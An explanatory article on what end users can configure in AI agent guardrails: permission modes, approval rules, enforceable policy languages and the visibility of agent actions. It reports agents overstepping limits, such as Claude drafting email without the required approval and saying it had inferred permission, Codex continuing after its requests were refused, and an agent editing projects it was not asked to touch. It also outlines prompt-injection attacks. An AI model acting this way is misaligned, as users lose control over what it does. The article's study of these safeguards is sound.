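# What end users can reasonably be expected to configure in AI safety guardrails

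## Guardrails, the people who set them and the controls users see

A guardrail is any limit on what an AI system may say or do. Developers train some guardrails into the model and build others into the software around it, which blocks certain operations regardless of the model's output. AI products that read mail, edit files and work in a browser leave users to set some of these limits through permission screens, mode selectors and lists of trusted sites.

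For example, a person with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, might want help with a full inbox and a folder of household documents. They meet four separate controls before they ask for anything. The first is Google's consent screen, which appears when they connect their Gmail account and mentions permission to send email. Claude can send, reply to and forward email, as Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains. By default it does so only after the user approves, except in "Auto mode", where mail can go out without a prompt unless an automated check flags it as risky. The second control is a long list of individual tools in the Gmail settings. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* reports that tools that only read start on "Always allow", while tools that write or delete start on "Needs approval". The person then chooses a folder and picks a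 mode in the message box.

This person is an end user, someone who uses an AI product for their own purposes and neither built it nor administers it for others. Anthropic is the provider, the company that develops the product and sets its built-in limits and defaults. With the mailbox and the folder connected, Claude works as an AI agent, a system in which a language model takes actions through software tools. Each request to another program, such as searching the inbox or sending a reply, is a tool call, and most of the controls described below decide which tool calls run. Some researchers use "guardrail" more narrowly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, uses "AI guardrail" only for a second model that checks the output of the first. The broad sense better fits what users see, because the same button often covers both a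 fixed rule and a model's verdict.

Much of the providers' safety advice concerns prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a page, message or file to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's guidance for the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their mail when one message contains an order to transfer $1,000. Anthropic says such an attack requires both that the agent can read content from outside the sources the user trusts and that it can take actions that could harm the user. Both conditions hold on the first day for the person with the newly connected Gmail account, since anyone who knows the address can email them and the agent can send mail.

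### The layers of limits

Between a planted message and a harmful action stand several layers of limits, and the end user sets only the last of them.

The first guardrail is model training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desired responses, to train Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions. This makes bad behaviour less likely, but Anthropic tells users that the chance of a successful attack is "still non-zero".

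The provider puts filters and fixed rules around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers (smaller programs that sort content into safe and suspect) over untrusted text before it can affect the model's behaviour. Cowork shows a prompt before permanently deleting any files, in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the browser version, lists actions that no user setting can unlock, including purchases, account creation and financial trades. OpenAI describes similar safeguards for its own agent: confirmations before high-impact actions, refusals of disallowed tasks, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise on certain sites.

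In a workplace, an administrator sets the next layer of controls. Anthropic lets the owners of a company account decide, for example, that Claude may search mail but never send it, and members cannot override this. Owners also decide whether the most convenient approval mode appears in members' menus, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. OpenAI gives its business customers a workspace-wide approval setting and separate settings for each app. Some business controls are much finer than any on the consumer screens. The person who builds an agent can restrict its email action to recipients at one domain, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Many private users would presumably like a similar rule, such as "only write to my family", but the permission levels OpenAI describes for personal accounts do not include one.

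The user's own settings come last and work within what the other layers leave open. They exist because people have different needs. Michael and Roesner give the example of a provider-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to send those details anywhere.

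A person at home has no administrator, so the choices that a company's IT department would make for its staff fall either to the provider's defaults or to the user. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that most new conversations on Enterprise plans start in Manual mode, in which the user approves actions one by one. On individual plans, Anthropic is rolling out Auto as the default, so the people with the least support start in a mode that requires fewer approvals. There may be good reasons for that, such as the tedium of constant prompts, but a private user who wants the stricter arrangement has to know that it exists.

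### What users can set

The most basic control is choosing what to connect. Claude can read and write files only in folders the user has connected, and the user can switch off each linked account from the chat box. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested access before they approve a connection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app or revoke access the outside account has already granted.

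Once a user has connected an account, standing permission rules determine whether the assistant may take a kind of action, must ask first, or may never take it. ChatGPT offers up to four levels for connected apps: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The last is not in the account-wide menu and, where it is available, appears only in the settings of a particular app or account. Claude has rules for each tool, so a user can let it search a mailbox but block it from sending email. Strawberry's *AI permissions*, the settings guide for a browser with built-in agents, also describes tool permissions for each connected app, along with controls on folder access.

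An approval mode applies on top of these rules and determines how often the agent stops for a runtime approval, which is a request during the work for the user to allow or deny one action. In some modes, an automated review replaces the user, and a model decides whether the action may run. The mode and the rules interact, and for Claude the interaction is complicated enough to need a table to explain it.

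| Mode in Claude Cowork | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always ask" | Tool set to "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | User decides | User decides | Never runs |
| Auto | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless an automated check flags it | User decides | Never runs |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | User decides | Never runs |

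Some of these combinations would surprise a user who relied on the labels alone. In Auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" can run without the user's approval, but it still goes through the automated check. "Always allow" skips that check too, so a user who chose it to avoid prompts in Manual mode has also removed a safeguard from Auto mode. "Always ask" replaces the automated check with the user's answer, which makes the user the only reviewer of that tool call.

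Other providers use similar words for different arrangements, so what a user learns about "auto" or "ask" in one product may be wrong in the next. Open WebUI is a chat interface that can run several companies' models. Its manual, *Approvals, plan mode, and review*, describes an "auto" mode that lets the agent read and search freely but requires approval before it writes a file or runs a command. Claude's Auto lets many such changes through unless a check flags them. Open WebUI's "ask" mode requires approval for every tool call. The corresponding choice in the ChatGPT desktop app, "Ask for approval", lets the agent edit files in its current workspace and run routine commands without asking, but it stops when it needs the internet or something outside the workspace. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of the company's permissions page, lists two further modes that users must first enable in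 the settings: "Auto-review", which sends those requests to an automated reviewer, and "Full access", which comes with a warning about data loss and leaks. Strawberry has only "Default" and "Ask Always".

Browser agents also use lists of sites. When Claude in Chrome reaches a site that requires approval, the user can allow a single action, decline, or choose "Always allow actions on this site". The extension keeps a list of approved sites, and the user can remove any of them later. It still asks for permission before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information on an approved site. Company administrators can add allowlists, which limit the agent to named sites, and blocklists, which override the user's approvals.

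Custom instructions differ from these controls because they are plain text. Claude's global instructions apply to every session, and Anthropic suggests using them for tone, output format and background on the user's role. A user can also type "never delete anything" into the same box, but the model receives this as a request, whereas setting the deletion tool to "Blocked" stops the call.

Optional high-security modes exist for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI announced one for business customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode replaces live web browsing with stored copies of pages and turns off the research and agent features. It is meant to block the last step of an attack, in which the agent sends private data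 to an outsider. A planted instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and the mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user on a personal account can turn the mode on with one switch and off for a single chat.

Parental controls and content filter levels both deal mainly with what a model may say or show to a particular person, and less with what an agent may do to someone's accounts and files.

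In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users configure boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 used runtime approval, and 14 let users write policies of some kind. None had users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, although eight academic papers had proposed it. The sample includes programming tools such as Cursor and Devin, so the figures are more representative of agents in general than of products for the general public.

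Any such inventory also goes out of date quickly. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, they found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, and Claude's chatbot had three settings for each tool. Since then, OpenAI has added ChatGPT's permission levels, and Anthropic has started rolling out Claude's "Always ask". Michael and Roesner also found that the agents' behavior did not always match the on-screen labels.

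### Preference, permission and security judgement

The controls above ask for different kinds of answer, even where they look alike.

A preference is something the user wants, such as short replies, a formal tone or invoices sorted by month. The user is the authority on it, and expressing it badly usually means having to try again. A permission sets what the agent may do. For example, it may read the inbox but not send from it, and it must stop before deleting a file. To give permission sensibly, a person has to understand the action and its effect on them, and know whether they would mind. A security judgement is about what is dangerous, such as whether an add-on does what it claims, whether a web page could carry planted text, or whether a tool call that looks routine could let data leave. The right answer depends on how the software works and what attackers do, not on what the user wants.

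Providers ask users for all of these, and often for a security judgement in the form of a permission. Anthropic advises users to choose "Always allow actions on this site" only for sites they completely trust, which requires them to judge the site's security. Skip mode requires broader trust, since Anthropic reserves it for cases where the user completely trusts "every action, connector, file, app, etc." in the task. Anthropic also explicitly asks Cowork users to stick to trusted add-ons and monitor the agent for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. It concedes that nobody should expect to validate every command, and tells users to look for unexpected patterns instead, such as access to files they never mentioned. That is easier than reading code, but users still need a sense of what a normal run looks like.

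Someone other than the user can also make the security judgement. When a ChatGPT user picks "Allow low-risk actions", OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk. This is simpler for the user, but they don't know exactly which actions they have allowed, because OpenAI gives only examples of what may need more review, such as sending a message or making a purchase. Lockdown Mode includes both arrangements. On a personal account, OpenAI has already decided which connections are too risky, and the user decides only whether the protection is worth the lost features. In a managed workplace, the administrator chooses the apps, with advice to avoid write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that a malicious outsider could not see the effects. Few private users could confirm this about their own calendar or shared folders.

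The person with the inbox and the household documents can say without help that they want polite replies. They can probably also require that nothing goes out in their name unread, if they find the setting that guarantees this and understand how it combines with the mode. It is much harder for them to judge whether a stranger's message could make the agent act against them, and the right setting for the send tool depends partly on that judgment. Whether end users can reasonably be expected to configure a control therefore depends on whether people without technical training can answer the questions it requires. Where they cannot, someone else has to make the decision, but under Anthropic's present guidance the user is responsible for the result.

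## What it takes to specify a guardrail that works

Suppose the person with the inbox and the household documents types "do not share my private information" into Claude's global instructions. Another adult in the house would understand roughly what they want, but software that blocks tool calls needs a more precise rule, with a definite result for every action the agent might attempt.

An enforceable guardrail works like a function in mathematics. It takes an action, the action's arguments and the context, and returns one of three answers:

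guardrail(action, arguments, context) = allow, ask or deny

The action is the operation the agent is about to carry out, such as sending an email. The arguments are its details, such as the recipient, the text and the attachments. The context is everything else that bears on the decision, including what the user asked for and what the agent has read so far. For an email with a tax return attached, the right answer might be "allow" if the user asked the agent to send it to the family's accountant, "ask" if the recipient is new, and "deny" if a stranger's message prompted it. The action is the same each time, so a single setting for "send email" cannot produce all three answers.

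### From a sentence to a rule

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and a response. In the main example, a user who regularly sends money to their son Bob tells an agent to transfer $100 to him. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, stops the transfer and asks the user. The usual payment goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob needs confirmation.

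In the same notation, a rule about private information might look like this:

```
rule @private_information_by_email
trigger
    send_email
check
    contains_sensitive_info
    !recipient_is_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule requires the agent to stop and ask before emailing sensitive information to someone who is not an approved recipient. Wang and colleagues suggest "contains_sensitive_info" as a check for messages that disclose things like passwords, and "recipient_is_approved" would work like the family-member check in the Bob example. Their experiments covered programming, robots and self-driving cars, so they did not measure how well an email rule would work.

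Formally, a rule is a triple (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of yes-or-no tests and E is a sequence of responses. Each test p takes the user's instruction u and the agent's history τ, which records its states and actions so far. The agent violates the rule when η occurs and p(u, τ) is true for every p in P. Because every test must be true, expressing an "or" requires a second rule or a more complex test. The available responses are to ask the user, stop the task, carry out a substitute action, or have the model re-examine and correct its plan, which again relies on the model's judgement.

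The rule is short because it names two tests without defining them, and most of the difficulty is in defining them. Somebody has to write the code that decides whether an email contains sensitive information, and they must know, for example, whether a home address counts as sensitive when the agent is ordering a parcel.

### What the author has to decide

Eight decisions lie between the sentence and a rule that works. The answers below are only one household's possible choices.

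| What the author must supply | A possible answer for "do not share my private information" |
|---|---|
| What the rule protects | Every file in the household folder, and any passport, tax or bank account number |
| From whom | Everyone except named relatives, the accountant and the family doctor |
| Which actions can reach it | Emails, calendar invitations, web forms, uploads, searches and add-ons |
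| Under what conditions the rule applies | In every task, including scheduled ones, unless the user names both the document and the recipient |
| Exceptions | The accountant may receive tax papers but no medical letters |
| What happens on a violation | The agent asks, and does nothing if no answer comes |
| How to test the rule | Try it with dummy documents, on requests that should succeed and requests that should fail |
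| When to revise it | When the family changes accountant, adds a new kind of document or connects another app |

Even specialists write unclear or conflicting rules about private information. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents. One benchmark for customer-relations agents contains the rule "If query asks private information, decline to answer" but does not explain what is private. Two of its tasks ask in almost identical words whether a sales lead should count as qualified, yet the agent is supposed to refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other. Other benchmarks have conflicting privacy requirements. One requires the agent to ask the user every time before it shares private information, and another requires it to judge whether the social setting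 makes sharing suitable.

The answer to "from whom" is less obvious than it seems. According to Anthropic's safety guidance, when Cowork opens a local file, Anthropic's servers process it. A user who meant that no company should see the file loses that protection as soon as the agent opens it. Most people who connect a folder presumably mean outsiders, but the sentence leaves this unclear. Researchers don't always specify the threat in their own designs either. Michael and Roesner found that six of the 21 permission systems they surveyed didn't describe it at all. Only one, GAAP, treated the agent's provider as someone the user might want protection from.

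A precise rule starts to differ from what the user wants when it has to cover conditions and exceptions. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline agent that must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". Code cannot reliably recognise an explicit request, so they suggest a narrower rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but the rule also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". The household could likewise replace "private information" with "any file from this folder". That rule would stop the agent from sending a party invitation saved there, but not from copying a passport number into the body of an email.

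A guardrail that asks the user what to do about a violation works only if the user is there to answer. Cowork's scheduled tasks can run while the user is away, so whoever writes the guardrail also has to decide what happens when nobody replies. Denying the action may interfere with the task less than one would expect, provided the agent receives the reason. Hong and colleagues compared agents with and without checks written in ordinary program code. With the checks, an in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, while the gains on airline tasks were small enough to be due to chance. They suggest that the error message helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

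Testing has to include things the rule should allow. When Wang and colleagues used AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robotic arm, it stopped every hazardous task they tried, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from about 59% to 54%. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files and directories in the examples. Newer models may well write better rules, though they would still have to guess what "unsafe results" means. In a household, the same errors could produce a rule that blocks every email with an address in the signature, or one that protects the passport but not the driving licence.

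Letting users revise permissions gets little attention in research. In Michael and Roesner's survey, only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems updated their policies from the user's answers while the agent worked, and users could not prevent or undo the update. Someone who allowed the agent to send a document to a former employer once might find that they had set a lasting rule.

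### Least privilege and failing closed

Two old principles of computer security reduce the number of cases that someone writing a guardrail has to foresee. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes both in its list of design principles for protecting information on shared machines.

Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises the inbox needs to read mail, but not to send it or open the household folder. If the user turns both of those off, the rule about private information has much less to cover. Anthropic's advice to make a separate working folder for Claude follows the same principle. But the user has to know in advance what a task requires, and someone who asks an agent to sort out an insurance claim may not know which accounts and files it will use. MiniScope, one of the systems in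 Michael and Roesner's survey, uses an optimisation program to work out the smallest set of permissions.

Failing closed means refusing anything that no rule permits. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. Wagner's lecture summary of the principles gives designers this rule: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

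The email rule above does the opposite, because AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule catches it, so any email that the sensitivity test misses goes out. Deleting the line "contains_sensitive_info" makes the rule fail closed for email, because the agent must then ask before it writes to anyone who is not on the approved list. The rule's author then needs only a list of names instead of a definition of "private", and the household can write that list better than any software company could. However, the agent must interrupt the user every time it writes to a new plumber, and the rule still allows it to send a medical letter to the accountant.

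This may be the best trade-off available to an end user, but only if the product has such a rule. The ChatGPT consumer permission levels described in the previous section do not include a list of approved recipients.

### Permissions that are safe apart and dangerous together

Prompt injection depends on an agent that can both read outside content and act on it. A user can reasonably accept either ability alone. If the agent can only read mail, a planted instruction may distort a summary, but the agent has no tool for sending money or documents. If it can send mail but reads only what the user types, an outsider has no obvious way to give it instructions.

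Two permissions that are each reasonable alone can be dangerous together, but permission screens usually have one line for each tool. A user with 20 tools makes 20 choices, although those tools form 190 pairs. A leak can also take three steps, such as reading a message, opening a file and sending it.

A rule can deal with this if its tests cover what the agent has already done. AgentSpec's tests can use the agent's history, so a programmer could write a rule that requires approval for every email after the agent has opened a message from an unknown sender. Another method is information-flow control, in which the software attaches labels to data and tools and follows the data as it moves. It allows public data to go to a private tool but blocks private data from going to a public one, so users don't have to think through every pair themselves. Someone still has to assign the labels, and Michael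 and Roesner found that users of such systems often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools.

The remaining option is to remove one of the ingredients, for instance by blocking the routes through which data can leave. This works only if the block covers every route, which security engineers call complete mediation. A user could easily get this wrong with Cowork's network permissions. They restrict outgoing connections, so a reasonable person might assume they limit everywhere the agent can send data. Anthropic warns that they do not apply to web search, web fetch (the tool that retrieves a page) or add-ons, including Claude in Chrome. Web fetch is separately limited to search results and addresses the user has shared. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that files once left through an approved domain.

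Data can also move between programs in ways the user would not think of as sharing. Anthropic notes that with its Excel and PowerPoint add-ins, Claude might move a chart from a spreadsheet into a presentation without the user explicitly directing it to. When the agent controls the screen, clicking a link in a permitted app can open an app the user has not permitted. A household's careful rule about email would cover neither case.

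### How research systems divide the work

If writing a full rule is too much to ask of a user, software can do part of it. Michael and Roesner divide the process into three stages: the user specifies a policy, the system derives an internal rule from it, and a mechanism enforces that rule. The table lists the main approaches in the 21 systems, some of which use more than one.

| Stage | Approach | Number of systems |
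|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The user states no policy | 5 |
| Specifying | The user writes ordinary sentences | 6 |
| Specifying | The user picks from fixed options | 5 |
| Specifying | The user assigns security labels | 3 |
| Specifying | The user writes structured rules | 2 |
| Specifying | The user can write anything, including program code | 1 |
| Deriving | A model predicts the policy from the request or context | 7 |
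| Deriving | A model translates what the user wrote | 4 |
| Deriving | A fixed procedure translates it | 2 |
| Deriving | The system uses the policy exactly as the user gave it | 9 |
| Enforcing | Ordinary code checks each action | 12 |
| Enforcing | A model checks each action | 3 |
| Enforcing | A model writes the checking code, for each request or once in advance | 4 |
| Enforcing | The user decides during the work | 3 |

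Six of the systems would accept "do not share my private information" as written. Usually a model then turns it into a structured rule, filling in what counts as private, who may receive it and what the exceptions are. If users never see the rule, they cannot tell whether it covers medical letters, for example. Systems that use a policy exactly as given avoid this risk, but most of them limit the user to fixed options or require a policy in a technical form.

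The survey compares the systems on three aims. Twelve keep the user's effort low. Eleven have formal specifications, meaning that their rules follow a precise logic or notation that software can check for consistency. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so the same action in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner say that no system fully achieves all three, but they list FORGE under all three without explaining why it falls short, so this finding depends partly on how strictly one counts.

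The trade-off is easy to see in individual systems. PRUDENTIA has a formal specification and deterministic enforcement, but it achieves this by asking the user to override its defaults on every request. AgentSpec has a formal notation, and Michael and Roesner call it the only system that supports truly arbitrary policies. They do not count its enforcement as deterministic, because a language model can write the code behind tests such as "contains_sensitive_info". None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code does what the policy requires.

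### How often policies are specific enough

Specialists who design security tests for agents have far more time and training than an end user, so their policies are a fair place to look for rules that meet the standard. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks and found only seven with policies concrete enough for someone to verify whether an agent had followed them. Of the rest, 49 had no stated policy, 19 had only broad goals with the key terms undefined, and five were unclear.

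Five of those seven had rules for the agent as a whole, and all five dealt with specialised agents, such as an airline assistant that can only look up and change bookings. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. This matters for end users because Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose. An airline can list its assistant's tools and write a rule for each, but a household cannot list everything it may ask for next month. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than the needs of working products.

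Once a rule is specific, it is often easy to enforce. The study analysed the policies of three benchmarks and found that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 95% needed only simple measures, such as checking that the person who cancels a ticket is the passenger named on it. A language model had written one of the policies, for a medical-records assistant. Without that policy, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts or common-sense judgement.

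The rules also needed enforcement outside the model. When the policy appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The lowest rate came from GPT-5 on airline bookings and the highest from medical tasks designed to provoke violations. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to be cautious about relying on a sentence in an instructions box.

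Even the researchers could not write every rule themselves, because ten of the medical requirements called for expertise they lacked, such as knowing the right dosage units for different drugs. End users, by contrast, know which relatives and documents matter, but usually have no way to know which tools could expose them.

### The labour of writing rules

Specifying a guardrail can take a long time, even for people who know their subject well. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and observed nine clinicians as they designed policies for how a language model should answer questions about mental health. The group held 19 workshops of 60 to 90 minutes over 15 weeks, from January to April 2024. That is 19 to 28.5 hours in total, though not everyone attended every workshop and part of the last three was spent trying out software. The experts first sorted example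 questions into categories, then drafted rules, merged similar ones and voted on them.

The experts spent much of their time on wording, which they and the organisers came to see as a poor use of clinical knowledge. Concrete scenarios helped more. After looking at an example of a user with dark thoughts, one expert saw that the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long the user had had them and what support they had. Another said that a mistake that kept recurring across the examples needed a rule to address it.

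The experts could not see what their rules did because they had no model that followed their draft policy. One worried that a seemingly good rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, an editor in which a group can change a policy and immediately see how a model following it answers the same scenarios. In sessions with 22 experts in mental health and law, groups produced more novel policies with PolicyPad than with a simpler tool. A rule about household documents is a much smaller job than a policy on mental health, but its author also needs realistic cases and a safe way to try the rule on them, and a permission menu provides neither.

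The problem is much older than AI agents. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with a good interface by the standards of the time. They gave participants chosen to resemble ordinary email users 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message. Most failed. Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, a report on the conference talk, writes that four of the 12 succeeded and three sent the secret unencrypted. The sample is small and the software is long out of date. Participants also had to carry out a procedure rather than write a rule, so the failure rate is weak evidence about permission settings in particular.

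The reasons Whitten and Tygar give for such failures apply more directly. People want to send email or browse the web, and security is a secondary goal that they easily put off. Security policies are also systems of abstract rules, and writing such rules is routine for programmers but may be alien to many other people. They argue that more automation would not solve this, because software can secure a communications channel but cannot decide which files someone wants to share. The right configuration is the one that does what the user wants, and only the user knows what that is, so the program can do little to check for mistakes.

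They add that once a secret has been unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not read it. If a household discovers a gap in its rule after the agent has emailed a passport scan, it can fix the rule but cannot get the scan back.

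## What users can see of an AI system's behaviour

A household can fix a gap in its rule only after somebody notices the gap. Once the agent has emailed the passport scan, someone might find the message in the sent folder that evening, hear about it months later from a bank, or never find out. Whether and when they find out depends largely on what the product shows them.

Visibility means that a user can tell what a system can do, what it is doing and what it has done. For the person with the inbox and the household documents, it would cover which accounts and folders Claude can reach today, which message it is writing now, and which files it opened this morning. People easily lose track of what an agent can reach. According to Anthropic's guide to connectors, Claude can use a connected app in a conversation even if the user doesn't name it. Claude may therefore use a calendar months after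 the user linked it, when the user has forgotten doing so.

An explanation has a different purpose, which is to tell users why the system did something. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports on people who used an agent that showed its work in steps, with an explanation beside each. They liked the steps, which made checking easier, but one participant complained that the agent did not say "why it chose that [specific] option" when there were several. Participants also struggled to see the calculations, because they could click on a cell to inspect its formula but could not practically do this across a large range. The household needs to know that the scan went out, and to whom, before an explanation of why is any use.

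A log makes behaviour visible only if somebody can find the relevant line and understand it. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people looked up facts in the records of an agent's machine-learning work. They answered 80% of the questions correctly with an existing dashboard and 93% with a redesigned display of the same runs. The sample is very small, but the participants had the record open and a list of questions to answer, while a person at home would have to work out what to look for. People also tend to consult logs late. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, one participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

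### Why a setting needs visible effects

There is a simple argument for the importance of visibility: nobody can correct a setting whose effects they cannot observe. It has four steps.

1. Whether a setting is right for a user depends on what the agent does under it.
2. The user learns what the agent does under it by observing the effects.
3. A user who cannot observe the effects therefore cannot tell a wrong setting from a right one.
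4. So that user cannot correct a wrong setting, except by luck.

People can learn what a setting does from the manual, a trial run or someone else. The manual helps only if the product behaves as described. A trial shows only what happened once, and a language model may respond differently to the same request tomorrow. Even a professional can run the wrong trial. For example, Anthropic warns owners of company accounts that testing connector limits with their own account may not show them what their staff see, because some limits apply only to members with a custom role.

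Other people can observe a setting's effects on the user's behalf. A researcher can publish a warning, and a provider can change a default. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because somebody still has to observe what the setting does, and it makes little sense to rely on users to correct effects they can't see. Step 4 also needs a caution, since a user who sees the problem still needs time to act and a control that works.

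Users also notice a setting that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose. A strict setting makes the agent stop, ask or fail right away, while a loose one lets work go smoothly until something goes wrong. Everyday use therefore gives people many more reasons to loosen a guardrail than to tighten one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

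### Labels and behaviour in five commercial agents

Users who cannot see a setting's effect directly must rely on its label. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how reliable these labels were in five commercial agents: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account and, where the product allowed it, gave it access to a test mailbox or a local folder. They then asked each agent to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email under every available setting, using a fresh session each time. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent could still act on it.

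The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's technical log marked the call as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

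A draft does little harm because nothing leaves the mailbox, so an automated reviewer could reasonably let it through. But the label implied that the user would decide, and few users would open a browser log to find out that the reviewer had decided instead. The only other settings at the time were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time.

Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke the permission. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them. The on-screen warning suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the only permanent ways to end it were to use the computer's own access controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

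Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no permission settings for its remote browser, although OpenAI has its own safeguards for the agent. The agent opened Gmail without the user's approval, which ordinary ChatGPT needed.

A provider can make automated review visible to users. Codex, for example, had an explicit setting for it. The setting was off by default, but once a user turned it on, it applied to every tool in the session.

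The walkthrough covers only two companies, and Michael and Roesner could not see the products' internal workings. However, they cite Zhang and Wang, who surveyed 18 web agents and found similar faults, including missing or deceptive options for revoking access and differences between the permissions users select and those that take effect.

Users who have Claude's newer "Always ask" setting can prevent actions from being approved without their knowledge. "Needs approval" keeps its name but still doesn't guarantee that users will be asked in Auto mode. Someone who chose it in spring for that purpose has to discover that a stricter option exists. Company owners who limit a connector for their staff still choose among the three older settings.

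ChatGPT's newer permission levels cover connected apps, but it is less clear whether users can also limit the agent's remote browser. Lockdown Mode turns the agent off, with no intermediate setting. It is also unclear whether Cowork users can now withdraw a folder permission from an old session.

The names of settings also change. Cowork's Manual mode was formerly called "Ask before acting", according to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party course, and Anthropic has also called it "Manually approve". A user following older instructions may not find the option under the name given there.

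In a workplace, Cowork ignores a member's saved "always allow" for tools that can change data and asks for approval in each task, unless the company's owner has turned on a separate setting. This is safer, but members can't tell from their own settings why they are still being asked.

### What software practitioners see

People who work with software every day should find it easier than most to follow what an agent is doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, about 70% of whom had at least six years' experience in IT. Eight survey respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about permissions.

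In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3% said they partly understood it and 0.9% said they did not understand it at all. Yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take, so at least a third of respondents reported both full understanding and doubts. These answers can be consistent, since someone may understand a tool well enough to know that its reports are unreliable. But Salerno and colleagues caution that people tend to overrate their understanding, and almost half of their interviewees described their own as partial or absent.

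The practitioners' understanding was mostly limited to what they could inspect. To find out what an agent had done, 73.9% reviewed its changes by hand, 67.0% looked at logs or the reasoning it displayed, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. One interviewee said they understood only the output and "observable things". Others could not tell how the agent chose its next step, when it would ask permission or where their data went. Users could see less when an agent handed parts of the job to other agents. One interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what these other agents are doing or what instructions they use.

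Refusing a request did not always make the agent's behaviour clearer. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The agent may have found a permitted route, but the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to one project and found that it had changed others as well.

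When Salerno and colleagues asked about transparency, 62.6% of respondents called their agents partly or conditionally transparent, 27.1% transparent and 8.4% not transparent. The improvements respondents wanted included lasting records or audit logs (57.9%), finer controls (56.1%), more transparency about the agent's activity (47.7%) and a clearer view of what it had accessed (45.8%). One interviewee wanted a map of their files showing the agent's route and everything it had looked at.

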